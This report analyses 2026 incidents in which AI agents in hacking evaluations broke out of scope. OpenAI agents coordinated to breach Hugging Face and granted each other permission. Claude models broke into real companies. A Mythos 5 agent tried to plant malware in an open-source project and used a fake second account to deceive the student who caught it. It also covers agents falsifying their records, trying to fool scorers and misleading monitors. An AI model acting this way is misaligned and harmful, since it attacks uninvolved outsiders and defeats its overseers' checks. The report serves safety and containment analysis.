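At first the repair seemed to work, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's premises. The first runs they examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8.

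The rebuild also did not change the models. Most of the agents in the July tests ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the internet connection were open. OpenAI later found that, over one of the training runs, the model probed the surrounding systems more often and engaged more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Leaving the route open in May therefore probably let the model practise using it.

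### From a request for help to the breach

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 9, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to get online more easily. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

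The agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11 and were running their own commands there by the afternoon. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the platform's public models and datasets.

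The agents also began giving each other permission. They developed conventions for reserving shared systems, pausing work and vetoing plans. One agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and continued without approval from anyone at Hugging Face or OpenAI.

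### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still active inside its research network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security alert reported unusual use of the package service's credentials. About two and a half hours later, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a company store, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

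OpenAI connected its test agents to the breach on July 20. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and when it asked the company to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents described the attack as they carried it out, but it took 11 days from their return to the internet to notice that something was wrong. Hugging Face had to work from the traces the agents left, and it recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. For some weeks, Hugging Face also disclosed more than OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while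 OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted its 23-page account with OpenAI's short list. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, or 22%. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the July board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

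This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks drew agents to the board, but part of the effect may be due to running time. Agents that cannot solve their task keep running after others have solved theirs and stopped, so they have longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to take part.

The tasks OpenAI's models had never solved are not quite the same as the impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, which is more than the share OpenAI's models had never solved. Models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route, because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, however the agent got it.

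Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks however they had obtained it, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their method. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check, which OpenAI had not included, and went into Hugging Face partly to find out how it worked.

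OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, software classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack. Giving agents credit for reporting broken tasks would probably have helped more, and OpenAI now says it is training them to report such tasks.

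### What the independent investigation found

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part in the attack. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

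No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered it, and some of those wrote that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. The last reason has some basis, since OpenAI does not seem to have given the agents an obvious way to report a problem. But none of them looked for a way to reach the people running the test, even though they had managed to get into another company's servers.

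Wijk and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to their investigation. They spent six days on site and had to rely for most of the reading on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes interpreted the behaviour they were reviewing charitably. The attacking agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least a small test of this. The rough numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that sent them, but their account of motives is less certain.

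OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

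The agreed scope also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and everything that happened in May. The investigators can therefore say a lot about what the agents did in July, but they did not examine who at OpenAI knew about the problem beforehand. The public has only OpenAI's account of that, although much of what the company admits is unflattering.

### What the missing safeguards might have done

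OpenAI ran these evaluations with safeguards off, without its misuse classifiers. The agents also lacked two protections that customers get, the production system prompt and the production harness. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, including one to stay within bounds. The harness is the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools.

After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Using the production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of trials. Part of the reduction could come from agents putting less effort into the hacking task overall, which would make the result less useful to a company trying to measure what its models can do.

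Even if the result holds, it would not make tens of thousands of agents safe. A hundredth of the 700 attackers is still seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and share them. With only seven agents, each would have had fewer others to help it or talk it out of its doubts, so the attack might well have stalled, but the test cannot show that it would have.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, and it ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

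That estimate is for the system OpenAI was running in late August, after it had used the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. The July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and when responders got one on June 27, they let the test continue. Still, the agents wrote so openly about hacking a third party that even a mediocre monitor would probably have caught some of it.

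### Containment, alignment or a bad decision

The breach can look like a containment failure, because the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a route out, whatever their goals. After July 20, OpenAI cut off outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes and then removed the package service from them. It could have done both on July 6, but that would have delayed its tests.

Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. They have a point about patching, since the agents found a new way out within two days of the rebuild. Removing a connection is more reliable than repairing it. But even a perfect barrier around the research network would have let the agents attack OpenAI's own systems inside it, as they did on July 19.

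The evidence for an alignment failure is in what the agents wrote, which shows that many recognised they were going beyond their task and carried on. OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents to coincide. That seems too generous, because at least a fifth of the benchmark was unsolved, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service.

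OpenAI's decision to run strong models with weak safeguards best explains the breach. The company could not have fixed its models' alignment in the three days between the outage and the restart, but it could have kept the tests switched off. By July 7, people at the company had seen agents get online without permission, use a message board and take over a server. OpenAI restarted the tests anyway, with no monitor reading the agents' reasoning.

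OpenAI has to test hacking ability with the classifiers off, or it will not know how dangerous a model is. The test did provide some evidence, since safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. But OpenAI could have kept on a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff without distorting the measurement, because such a monitor does not make the agent any worse at hacking.

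Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The people who approved the restart may not have known what their colleagues had seen in May, which would make the decision less reckless than it looks from outside. But OpenAI was responsible for getting that information to them. Its two accounts of August 26 differ slightly in how much blame OpenAI accepts. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have". The blog post is right, at least about June 27, when the responders already knew about the message board and could have stopped a running test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

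## A testing partner's open connection: Anthropic, Irregular and three breached organisations

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, some of its staff already knew that agents had been getting online, but nobody at Anthropic did. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for signs of internet access. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations.

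Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them led to break-ins, four at the same organisation. All six took place in an environment run with Irregular, the testing firm that Meta also used. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review. On July 27, it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

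### How nobody opened the connection

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular supplied the scenario, with a fictional company to attack. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected.

Anthropic blames both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular intended the machines to be online while Anthropic assumed they were not, whereas a misconfiguration means that somebody set them up wrongly. Anthropic doesn't explain who assumed what, but it says neither company knew about the open connection.

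Either way, nobody had to approve the access. A machine in a data centre can usually send requests out unless somebody blocks it, and when two companies are involved, each can assume that the other has done so. Checks also have to cover every machine the model can reach. In one of the three incidents, the way out ran through the practice targets, so testing only the machine where the model started would have missed it.

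Reviewers were also unlikely to notice afterwards. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

### What the three models did

Claude Opus 4.7 did the damage that Anthropic considered most serious in July. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real one. After failing against the practice target, the model found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live production data. In all four runs, the model wrote at some point that the system was real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on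 September 9, adds that the model deleted a user's account in the most aggressive run.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's credentials leaked, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the clocks showed 2026.

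An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that the network was a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped the attack.

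In July Anthropic pointed out that its newest model had behaved best, but rightly warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. For the September report, Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the company, letting it take up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

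Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic does not describe anyone stepping in to end any of them. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

### From a faulty test to a faulty model

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for it to mistake real systems for simulated ones. On August 31 Anthropic still described a failure of operational security, but it also named two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

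In September the company withdrew the July reading. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

The case against Mythos 5 rests on several experiments. In one, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of it and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% as probably real. In the original run, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet after about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original often ignored. But the original described 72% of the results as part of a simulation, so inattention can't explain most of the gap.

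Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. This is fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not continue because of its stated belief that it was in a simulation.

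Opus 4.7 had a different weakness in that it identified the company as real but treated access as permitted. In unedited replays it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A firmer message from the operator cut the rate to zero. A clear statement of scope would probably have prevented this incident, even with the connection open.

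Some of Mythos 5's behaviour may result from a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained one version of the model on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that an impossible task was impossible, and another version without those tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

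Newer models look better than Mythos 5, though not clearly better than older ones. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact figures, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because models that called the environment a simulation were correct. Still, the results give little reason to expect more capable models to handle such situations better without further work.

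Others put the blame mostly on the test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the cases a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. Security executives make a similar argument in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, and one of them calls the incidents preventable mistakes. They were, and Anthropic agrees that a sealed environment would have stopped them. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach real companies. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached one, or why Mythos 5 went to lengths that no ordinary exercise would require.

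### The incident the first review missed

The September report also disclosed the January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abandon a broken exercise, and this brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the July search, partly for speed, and the agent had missed a whole batch of transcripts from tests with internet access.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software first searched for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, though it depends on Claude's judgement of transcripts that often record Claude's own behaviour.

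According to Anthropic, the January model used the same route out that the internal research model found months later. If someone had read the January transcript promptly and Irregular had closed that route, at least one of the later break-ins would probably not have happened.

The Next Web notes that companies are legally required to report an incident only once they know about it. Few developers could afford a search on this scale, and this rule gives companies little reason to pay for one.

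### The same door at Meta and Google

Other laboratories were also using Irregular. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Willison (2026) quotes Meta's confirmation that its model had exploited a security flaw at another company, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations in testing with Irregular, and CTech traced the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to one configuration error.

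Google's case was the last to become public. In May, a Gemini model got into three companies during a test with Irregular, after looking for a fictional target that shared its name with a real business. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). The Opus 4.7 case involved a similar coincidence of names. Neither Google nor Anthropic has named the companies affected, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models attacked the same company.

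Google said the event had not warranted disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified the system as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites people to look for flaws and pays them for what they report. The comparison fails because the three companies had not invited Gemini to test their systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google also did not consider the episode misalignment, because the model had stopped. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better evidence than Anthropic had for its research model. But Anthropic's replays show that a single good outcome can be misleading, and Gemini stopped only after it had got in.

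An Irregular spokesperson said the same issue had affected all the laboratories and that the company had fixed every known problem on its side, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. When laboratories share a testing partner, one customer's search can lead to a repair for all of them, but one error can also expose them all, as this one did for months.

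At least one other evaluator, METR, has checked its own tests. It said on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's may have missed one too.

### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic says it also follows.

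By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The partner verifies this before every evaluation. It also asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet connection beyond the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

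Partners must also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible one tend to look for other targets. This is sensible, but a check made in advance would have missed the problem in two of the four incidents, because Opus 4.6 broke its target during the run and the research model's target expired after 24 hours. A working command for giving up would help in both cases. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with such a command and a promise of no penalty for using it, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

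Every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope and phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions. Anthropic gives the example of writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose the prompt says that the model has no internet access, but the model tries a web address and a page loads. Either the prompt is wrong or the page is fake. A model that relies on its prompt will lean towards treating the page as fake, and attacking a fake company harms nobody. Even if the model concludes that the page is real, it has broken no rule, because the description doesn't forbid anything. The instruction applies whether the connection is open or closed and whether the page is real or fake, so the model should stop without having to settle either question first.

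An instruction can lose its effect as a run continues. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. These replays began when the model was already misbehaving, and an instruction given at the start might prevent the misbehaviour. But the full run had almost 1,900 actions, and one instruction may not remain effective for that long. OpenAI's agents also knew that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway.

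The last practice, live monitoring, is therefore essential. A monitor that is given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, ends the run if the model goes out of scope, and alerts a person. Watching the traffic matters because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic found that one of its transcript-review systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

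### Who answers for a shared environment

Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic wrote the prompt and chose to run the models without their usual safeguards. Either company could have checked the connection or read the logs. In July Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a more useful attitude than the one in Meta's statement, which attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. But it applies only to the repairs and doesn't settle who owes what to the company whose user records Opus 4.7 changed.

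The law may not settle it quickly. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, argued in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and bring charges if an offence is plausible. That seems too confident for the United States, where prosecutors have wide discretion. The main US hacking law also requires intentional access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular meant the models to access anyone's systems. A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, but a victim would first have to learn of the attack, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact heard about it from Anthropic.

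The laboratory is the better party to hold responsible to outsiders. It decides whether to remove the safeguards, it can set the same conditions for every partner, and it has the transcripts. The partner should still answer to the laboratory for the state of the network. For each run, one named person should have to confirm that the connection is closed. Anthropic's published practices require this check but do not specify who must confirm it.

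An outside account may come from METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. These terms should let METR test Anthropic's account of its models. METR would probably also need access to Irregular's records and staff to find out how the connection came to be open, but Anthropic did not mention either when it described the terms.

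## The UK AI Security Institute opens the internet on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, deliberately connected its test machines to the internet, whereas Anthropic had believed its own were offline. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The models had live internet access, and the developers' misuse classifiers were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions on the internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

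### What the agents were told

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it included no rules for using the internet and no instruction against deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

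In some runs, staff also gave agents working on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The mistake led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. But some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way, so the wrong prompt only partly explains the behavior.

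AISI had good reason to expect trouble. On July 21 it had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in hacking tests by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach its goal. Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach the same day, and AISI started its own test four days later. AISI admits it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. WebGPT's developers risked the same mistake in 2021 when they relied on their model's weakness without saying when to reassess it.

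### The student and the maintainer

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for terms related to the exercise and found myNetwork, a small program for scanning networks. The developer who maintains it had nothing to do with the test, but their email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in the range's records. The agent took this coincidence as a sign that it could get in through the developer.

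The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. It proposed a change to myNetwork that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. It also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware while looking for projects that would improve his chances of an internship, and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then agreed with itself from a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent also replaced the malware with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accident.

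Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Claude about it and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change.

AISI found no resulting harm, although the agent did briefly get into a sandbox where a suspicious member of the public was testing its code, according to a diagram that Willison describes. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, in this case that of an unpaid student who thought he was arguing with two people.

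Sol's actions were less serious. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left public, registered accounts with outside services, and exposed attack files meant for the range to the internet. There is no evidence that anyone outside the test encountered those files.

### Three days to an alert

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and no monitor was checking the agents' actions in real time. An agent that used only the ordinary connection AISI had given it would not have triggered this alert.

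AISI suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Sol, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and began searching about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Staff must now justify internet access for a test, which they could previously grant by default. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations but had left internet access open in its cyber ranges. It is now adding network controls to the ranges, as well as a monitor that can block actions during a run and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

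### Ten runs in 122

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval is calculated as if the runs were independent and equally risky, but they were neither. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its GitHub login where others could find it, and later agents reused accounts and files from earlier runs.

The 8.2% also depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. Both of Sol's out-of-scope actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44.

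AISI's 8.2% isn't comparable with the rate from Anthropic's July review, which found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, about 1,900 times lower. All of AISI's runs had an open internet connection, whereas Anthropic was searching its records to find out which of its runs had one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's runs as only "potentially Internet-capable". Most of them probably had no open connection, so the models in them couldn't have broken into a real company.

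The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI's 19 actions include steps such as registering accounts with outside services, and AISI's total might well be zero by Anthropic's standard.

Neither figure gives a rate for released products. Both organisations removed safeguards and told the models to attack something, and some of AISI's agents also had the wrong prompt. Most customers do none of this. But they give agents their own passwords and together run far more sessions than any tester, so a much lower rate per session could still produce more incidents.

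### The dispute over connected testing

In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that to measure what a model can do, testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A real attacker has the internet, so an offline test may understate how much a model would help one. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has an interest here, because its own errors had let models get online. That is a fair reason to question Lahav's motives, but it doesn't rebut his argument. AISI says the behaviour went further than it had anticipated, and agents could not have shown that behaviour on a range with no strangers to deceive.

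The objection is that outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it. Demir and the maintainer did not know a test was taking place. AISI could not have asked for their consent beforehand, because nobody knew whom the agent would pick. Some victims may never find out. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal there may be more cases nobody is aware of.

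Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". This is true in 2026, but it is not a reason to test them there deliberately.

Lahav's argument would justify a live connection for a test that needed one, but AISI's agents needed it mainly to download tools, which a much narrower connection would have allowed. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. With the classifiers off as well, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

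### Permitted sites, go-betweens and simulated internets

Testers could limit agents to a short list of permitted sites. The agents would then lose any tool the testers had not thought of, and the test might understate their ability. The list could also protect outsiders less than it seems to, because GitHub, where the agent tried to sabotage myNetwork, would be on almost any list of places to get hacking tools. Testers would therefore also have to limit what agents can do on each site, for example by allowing downloads but blocking logins and posts. They would still see a blocked attempt to post, but not what the agent would have done next if the post had gone through.

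A person could also stand between the model and the outside world. When ARC tested GPT-4 in 2023, its researchers intercepted the model's emails and wrote the replies. This protects strangers and keeps the conversation realistic, but it is very slow. AISI's worst run lasted more than 34 hours, and for much of that time someone would have had to simulate GitHub and play the parts of two developers and a suspicious student.

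A second AI model can also simulate the internet, inventing a plausible response to every search, login and message so that nothing reaches the real one. Testers can then repeat a dangerous moment as often as they like. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this method to replay the attack on myNetwork.

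A long-running agent replaces its history with a summary from time to time so that it doesn't run out of memory. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malware and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when asked directly, it generally answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Clearer instructions would therefore help a lot, but they would not make it safe to leave the internet connection open. It would have been wrong to run this experiment on the real maintainer.

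A simulated internet's main weakness is that it contains only what its builders, or the model running it, can supply. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduces offline the beginning of the Hugging Face incident, when agents with impossible tasks asked for help on a message board. It does not reproduce the next step, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test cannot recreate. AISI simulated supply-chain attacks after a live agent had shown it what to look for.

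### What simulation showed about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a fully simulated test of OpenAI's model. Each run gave the model a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Nobody asked for a supply-chain attack, and the simulated software maintainers were out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 such scenarios on eight models with the misuse classifiers off. Astra tried to deliver malware in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol.

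OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in that test and Astra never did. Both results may be right, because a model can stay within its limits in one kind of task and justify exceeding them in another. Astra's written reasoning in AISI's test sometimes classed the attacks as allowed. AISI's simulation revealed a weakness that OpenAI's test had missed, without putting a real maintainer at risk.

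Astra may have behaved worse because it recognised the simulation. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might have been more careful with a real maintainer.

Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such results as important evidence. The attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real. Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July, so a model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real will sometimes attack real targets. OpenAI has reported models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

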